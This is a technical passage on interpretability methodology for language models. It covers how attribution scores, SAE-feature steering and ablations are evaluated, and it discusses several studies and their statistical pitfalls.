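The size and direction of a feature's effect need separate measurements. Suppose three features have attribution scores of 3, −2 and 1, but their measured effects on the output are −3, 2 and −1. The scores rank the effects perfectly by size but get every direction wrong. Studies often report both results as rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. But a rank correlation of signed values does not measure whether the signs agree. If the scores are 1, 2 and 3 and the effects are 3, 2 and 1, every sign is right but the rank correlation is −1.

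A large effect means little unless comparable features have smaller ones. Most features are inactive at any given position, and ablating an inactive feature changes nothing, so features chosen at random are an easy comparison. In their study of a truth probe, for example, Tiwari and colleagues matched their random sets to the other sets only in the number of features. Cho and colleagues used a harder test, comparing each of their single-word features with five random features of similar activation from the same SAE, at the same positions. Ablating the single-word features still did more damage, even among the quarter with the weakest activations.

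For sets of features, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds random features until their combined contribution to the activation vector is about as long as that of the tested set. Matching the number of features would not ensure similar lengths, because two features at right angles with activations of 3 and 4 contribute a vector of length 5, while two with activations of 0.3 and 0.4 contribute one of length 0.5. Some researchers instead divide each effect by the size of the edit. Noël found that this choice alone could reverse the outcome of a comparison, so a study should state which method it used.

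Finally, a researcher who tests 100 features with no effect should expect about five to pass the usual 5% significance threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure corrects for this by sorting the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finding the largest $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)} \le 0.05\,\frac{i}{m}$$

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, set at 5%, finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest of $m$ p-values is at most $0.05i/m$, then accepts the results with the $i$ smallest p-values. Under its assumptions, on average at most 5% of the accepted results are false. If only one of eight tests is to pass, its p-value must be at most 0.00625.

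### Attribution scores and measured effects in GPT-2

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, by Samuel Xie and Noura Al-Moubayed (October 2026), applies much of this protocol. The researchers used GPT-2 Small, an SAE with 32,768 features at layer 7, and SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative. They trained a linear probe and a small MLP probe to predict each sentence's sentiment from the feature activations at its last token. The linear probe was right on 76% of validation sentences and the MLP probe on 74%. They tested the 116 features that had a non-zero weight in the linear probe and were active on at least 5% of validation sentences.

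Three methods scored each feature's contribution to each probe's output: SHAP (a family of methods based on Shapley values), integrated gradients, and gradient times (input minus baseline). The baseline was the average activation over 100 sentences. For a linear probe, all three reduce to the same formula, so they agree by definition. For the MLP probe, the pairwise correlations between their rankings were 0.42, 0.62 and 0.80.

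Xie and Al-Moubayed measured effects on GPT-2 itself as the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful" after each sentence. They steered with one feature at a time at the last token, scaling the edit to the feature's usual activation, and compared the result with an unedited reconstruction. The table shows rank correlations between the scores and these effects. An asterisk marks correlations that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

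| Probe | Score | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP and both gradient methods | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| MLP | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| MLP | Integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| MLP | Gradient times (input minus baseline) | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| MLP | Size of the probe's weights | −0.011 | not applicable |

The attribution methods agreed with each other much more than any of them agreed with the effects of steering GPT-2. They weakly predicted the size of an effect but did not predict its direction. When the researchers steered at every token instead of only the last one, the correlation with effect size for SHAP with the MLP probe fell to 0.210 and was no longer significant.

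The researchers also drew ten random samples of 20 features, and none of the correlations was significant after correction across all the samples. This is only weak evidence that the correlations are absent, because with 20 features even a correlation of 0.448 was barely significant before correction.

### Why averaging can hide the direction

The scores in the table are averages over many sentences, which probably explains much of the failure to predict direction. For the linear probe, the average score of feature $j$ is

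$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar x_j - b_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar x_j$ is the feature's average activation on the test sentences, and $b_j$ is its average on the baseline sentences. Both sets of sentences come from the same collection, so the two averages are close, and the sign of their difference depends largely on chance. A feature with a weight of 2 and averages of 0.48 and 0.50 gets a score of −0.04, although raising its activation always raises the probe's output.

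The probe's weight keeps its sign, which may be why it was the only score in the table to predict direction. Steering also measures how the output changes when the feature increases, so it is closer to a weight than to a contribution. The MLP probe's SHAP scores have a similar problem, because they sum to the difference between the probe's average outputs on two similar sets of sentences.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared these averages, which they call global scores, with local scores computed for one sentence at a time. For each of 100 sentences, they took the 20 features with the largest local SHAP scores and the 20 with the largest global scores, ablated each feature separately, and correlated the scores with the effects of ablation.

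| Probe and measure | All candidates: local / global | Active features only: local / global |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, size | 0.414 / −0.269 | 0.202 / 0.285 |
| Linear, direction | 0.135 / −0.158 | 0.144 / −0.311 |
| MLP, size | 0.345 / −0.223 | 0.077 / 0.371 |
| MLP, direction | 0.102 / −0.239 | 0.094 / −0.438 |

When all candidate features are included, local scores seem far better than global scores at predicting the size of an ablation's effect, partly because they reflect which features are active. Many features with large global scores are inactive in any particular sentence, and ablating them has no effect. Once the researchers excluded inactive features, local scores predicted size no better than global scores for the linear probe and worse for the MLP probe.

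The local scores' advantage in predicting direction remained, and the researchers conclude that averaging destroys information about direction. The formula above gives a more specific reason, at least for the linear probe. The global scores have largely random signs, which are the same for all 100 sentences, so the correlation can be consistently negative by chance. Even the local scores predicted direction only weakly, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.14.

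### Sentences with a word inserted or deleted

Low correlations could mean that the scores are wrong or that the test cannot detect a correct score. To find out which, Xie and Al-Moubayed made 200 minimal pairs in which they knew what had changed the sentiment. For the 100 insertions, they added a clause such as "it was wonderful." to a sentence without sentiment words. For the 100 deletions, they removed the only sentiment word from a sentence.

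They then checked whether local SHAP scores identified the features whose activation had changed. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen changed feature scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so chance is 0.5. They also ablated features in the edited sentence and correlated the effects with the SHAP scores.

| Edit | GPT-2's output moved as expected | AUROC for changed features | Correlation with ablation effects |
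|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 70% | 0.792 | 0.536 |
| Deletion | 77% | 0.520 | 0.254 |

The scores identified which features had changed after insertions, but failed to do so after deletions, even though GPT-2's output changed slightly more often after deletions. The researchers suggest that a deletion makes small changes to many features. They conclude that attribution detects the presence of an influence more reliably than its absence.

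The result has two other possible explanations. First, the scores are for the edited sentence, where features that depended on a deleted word may be inactive and therefore unlikely to score highly. Second, the inserted clause is next to the last token, where the researchers read the activations, while a deleted word can be anywhere in the sentence. Scoring the original sentence of each deletion pair would test the first explanation, and deleting words only near the end would test the second.

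The success with insertions is also less specific to each sentence than it seems. The global scores, which are the same for every sentence, had the same AUROC of 0.792. Many insertions probably changed the same features, since they all added the same short clause.

### A probe is not the model

All the attribution scores in this study explain a probe, while the interventions measure effects on GPT-2's output. The probe uses whatever activations help it predict whether a review is positive, and some of these may not affect whether GPT-2 outputs "wonderful" or "awful". Tiwari and colleagues found this kind of difference between their truth probe and the model. The scores may therefore explain the probe accurately even though they only weakly match the intervention results in GPT-2.

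The GPT-2 study is good evidence against using a probe's attribution scores to explain the language model, and against treating agreement between methods as confirmation. It doesn't test feature-to-output attribution computed on the model itself. Guo and colleagues tested this and found that gradients usually predicted the sign of a non-zero ablation effect. The two results are not directly comparable, because Guo and colleagues measured sign agreement and the GPT-2 study reports rank correlations. A direct comparison would compute the gradient of the "wonderful" minus "awful" difference for the same 116 features and compare it with the effects of the same interventions.

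### Whether an explanation extends to other prompts

An ablation may confirm that "praise" contributed to one answer without showing whether the model usually classifies reviews this way. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested two properties relevant to this question in circuits, the sets of internal parts that attribution identifies as responsible for a behaviour. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur across prompts for a task, and specific if ablating it damages that task more than ablating another task's circuit does.

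They used 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks, including addition, logic, science questions and identifying an indirect object. For each prompt, they kept the highest-scoring 10% of parts. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of these sets. They measured consistency as the average share of each prompt's set that belonged to the task's circuit. Their measure of specificity for task $A$, among $n$ tasks, is

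$$\text{specificity gap} = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \ne A}\Delta_A^B$$

where $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$.

The main experiments covered five models. When the parts were whole attention heads and MLP blocks and the attribution method was integrated gradients, median consistency was 88.6%, but the average specificity gap was only 0.7 percentage points. When the parts were individual neurons, consistency was 3.9% and the gap was 29.4 points. Li and Subramani also tested SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. The table gives averages over tasks for that model, except for the consistency of heads and blocks, which is a range. The gap is a share of the original accuracy.

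| Parts | Consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 91–100% | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

SAE features behaved much like neurons. Their consistency ranged from 2–5% on logic and science questions to 41% on addition, so most features in an explanation of one answer would not recur in explanations of similar answers. An explanation of a single answer can still be correct, but this low consistency is a reason not to treat it as a general account of the task.

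The effects of ablation were also only partly specific to the task. On four tasks, ablating the task's own features removed between 55% and 100% of the original accuracy, but ablating another task's features still removed 26–31%. A researcher who tested only the task of interest could mistake general damage for evidence of a task-specific mechanism. Ablating "praise" on arithmetic questions as well would be a simple check for this.

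The choice of attribution method affected which heads and blocks were in a circuit more than the choice of task did. For the same task, circuits found with integrated gradients overlapped with those found with relevance propagation (RelP) by an average of 0.23, where 1 means identical. Circuits found with integrated gradients for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

The SAEs in this study left between 6% and 53% of the variance in activations unexplained, depending on the layer. Li and Subramani added this missing part, the SAE error, back and held it at its value from the unedited prompt. This made the unedited run identical to the original model, but it probably weakened the ablations. When they ablated a feature at an early layer, the errors at later layers stayed the same, so the ablation could not affect the output through them.

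A failed ablation is hard to interpret, as one result from the indirect-object task shows. Ablating the 256 features shared by at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own highest-scoring 10% of features reduced the probability of the correct name by a factor of at least 160,000. The researchers conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. This is plausible, but the second ablation removed many more features, about 1,100 to 3,100 per prompt, so the size of the edit may explain part of the drop in probability.

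### Why successful steering does not prove natural use

As with the "provocative" feature in OpenAI's study, successful steering does not show that a direction produced the original answer. One reason is that the edit may activate one of the hidden pathways discussed earlier. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call these dormant parallel pathways.

Suppose an activation vector has two entries. The first is 1 when a text contains praise and 0 otherwise, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0 on ordinary text, and the model's output is three times this second entry. Replacing the vector from a neutral text, $(0, 0)$, with the one from a favourable text, $(1, 0)$, doesn't change the output. But if a researcher copies only the part along the direction $(1, 1)$, the vector becomes $(0.5, 0.5)$ and the output rises by 1.5. The direction distinguishes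 favourable texts from neutral ones and changing it affects the output, yet the model doesn't use it to respond to praise.

In this example, copying part of the vector has a larger effect than copying all of it, because the remaining part, $(0.5, -0.5)$, would lower the output by 1.5. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proved that, to first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

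One method trains a direction to change the model's answer. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the trained direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole vector. Training directions to match the effect of the whole vector instead removed most of this excess. The excess therefore came mainly from the training objective, and a larger effect was not stronger evidence that the model used the direction.

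SAE training does not reward such effects, but a researcher who tests thousands of features and keeps those that steer most strongly introduces a similar bias. A useful comparison is to copy the whole activation vector from a contrasting prompt. If changing one feature has a larger effect than copying the whole vector, the researcher should find out what the rest of the vector does.

The effect of steering a feature also depends on its strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B whose label concerned disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, the model included a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Adding the feature's direction at a strength of 1,000 removed all the disclaimers, the opposite of what the label suggests. At 500, the model wrote in a contemplative voice,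 but only a minority of the responses were fully coherent.

The activation vectors had an average length of about 1,577, so these were very large edits. A researcher can learn more about how the model normally uses a feature by slightly raising and lowering its activation from the level the prompt produced. Large edits need to be compared with edits in random directions that distort the vector by the same amount, although in this study the random edits also reduced the variety of words in the model's responses by about a third.

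### Why an ablation without effect does not prove irrelevance

If ablating "praise" leaves the answer unchanged, another feature may have been sufficient, as in the mediation example. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a similar pattern. Their model could still write a recipe after they subtracted any one of three features at a strength of 500, but it produced placeholder text when they subtracted all three. Random directions that distorted the vector about as much rarely had this effect. However, the researchers subtracted a fixed amount at every position, whether or not the features were active there. The result shows that the features interact under steering, but only an ablation could show whether the model needed them.

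Later parts of a model can also offset the effect of an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) measured this compensation by summing the resulting changes in later layers' direct effects. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found compensation across many later layers, though it was noisy and varied in amount.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of the apparent repair is opposition that was already present before the ablation. For example, a feature might add 1.0 to the output score directly, while a later neuron responds to the feature by subtracting 0.8. Ablating the feature removes both effects, so the score falls by only 0.2. This is the correct net effect, but it hides the large direct contribution. A gradient also gives 0.2 because it includes both effects, so agreement between the two measures would not reveal the opposition.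 A backup that switched on only after the ablation would instead produce a large gradient and a small ablation effect.

To distinguish these cases, Ahmad and colleagues changed the neurons that mattered most for true-or-false answers in four language models by varying amounts. They then measured the contribution $E$ of neurons and other directions in later layers. Within the natural range of activations, it followed a straight line:

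$$E(\lambda) = E_0 + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 for the original activation, −1 for the activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 halfway between them. A negative $\gamma$ means that the later direction opposes the original signal. Of 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. A backup that switches on at some threshold would have produced a bend in the line.

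The same scale shows that setting an activation to zero can be an odd test. If a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one, the neutral value is 4 and zero corresponds to $\lambda = -4$, far past the value for the false statement. If the activation is instead 3 on the true statement and 5 on the false one, zero corresponds to $\lambda = 4$, so the ablation strengthens the signal for "true". Ahmad and colleagues did not study SAE features, for which zero usually means that the feature is inactive. But the same problem can arise with a feature that is active on both prompts, such as one for film vocabulary, if its strength differs between them.

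A null result also applies only to the prompts tested. Grant and colleagues describe edits that have no effect in one context but change the model's behaviour in another.

If ablating "praise" doesn't visibly change the model's answer about the film review, a researcher should first check the difference between the logits of "positive" and "negative", since the answer can stay the same after a large change in this difference if it was large to begin with. The researcher can next ablate "praise" together with other features that supported "positive", and then set "praise" to its value on a hostile review instead of zero. If the effect is still small, the researcher can measure it over many similar reviews and report a confidence interval, which bounds how much the feature could affect those answers.
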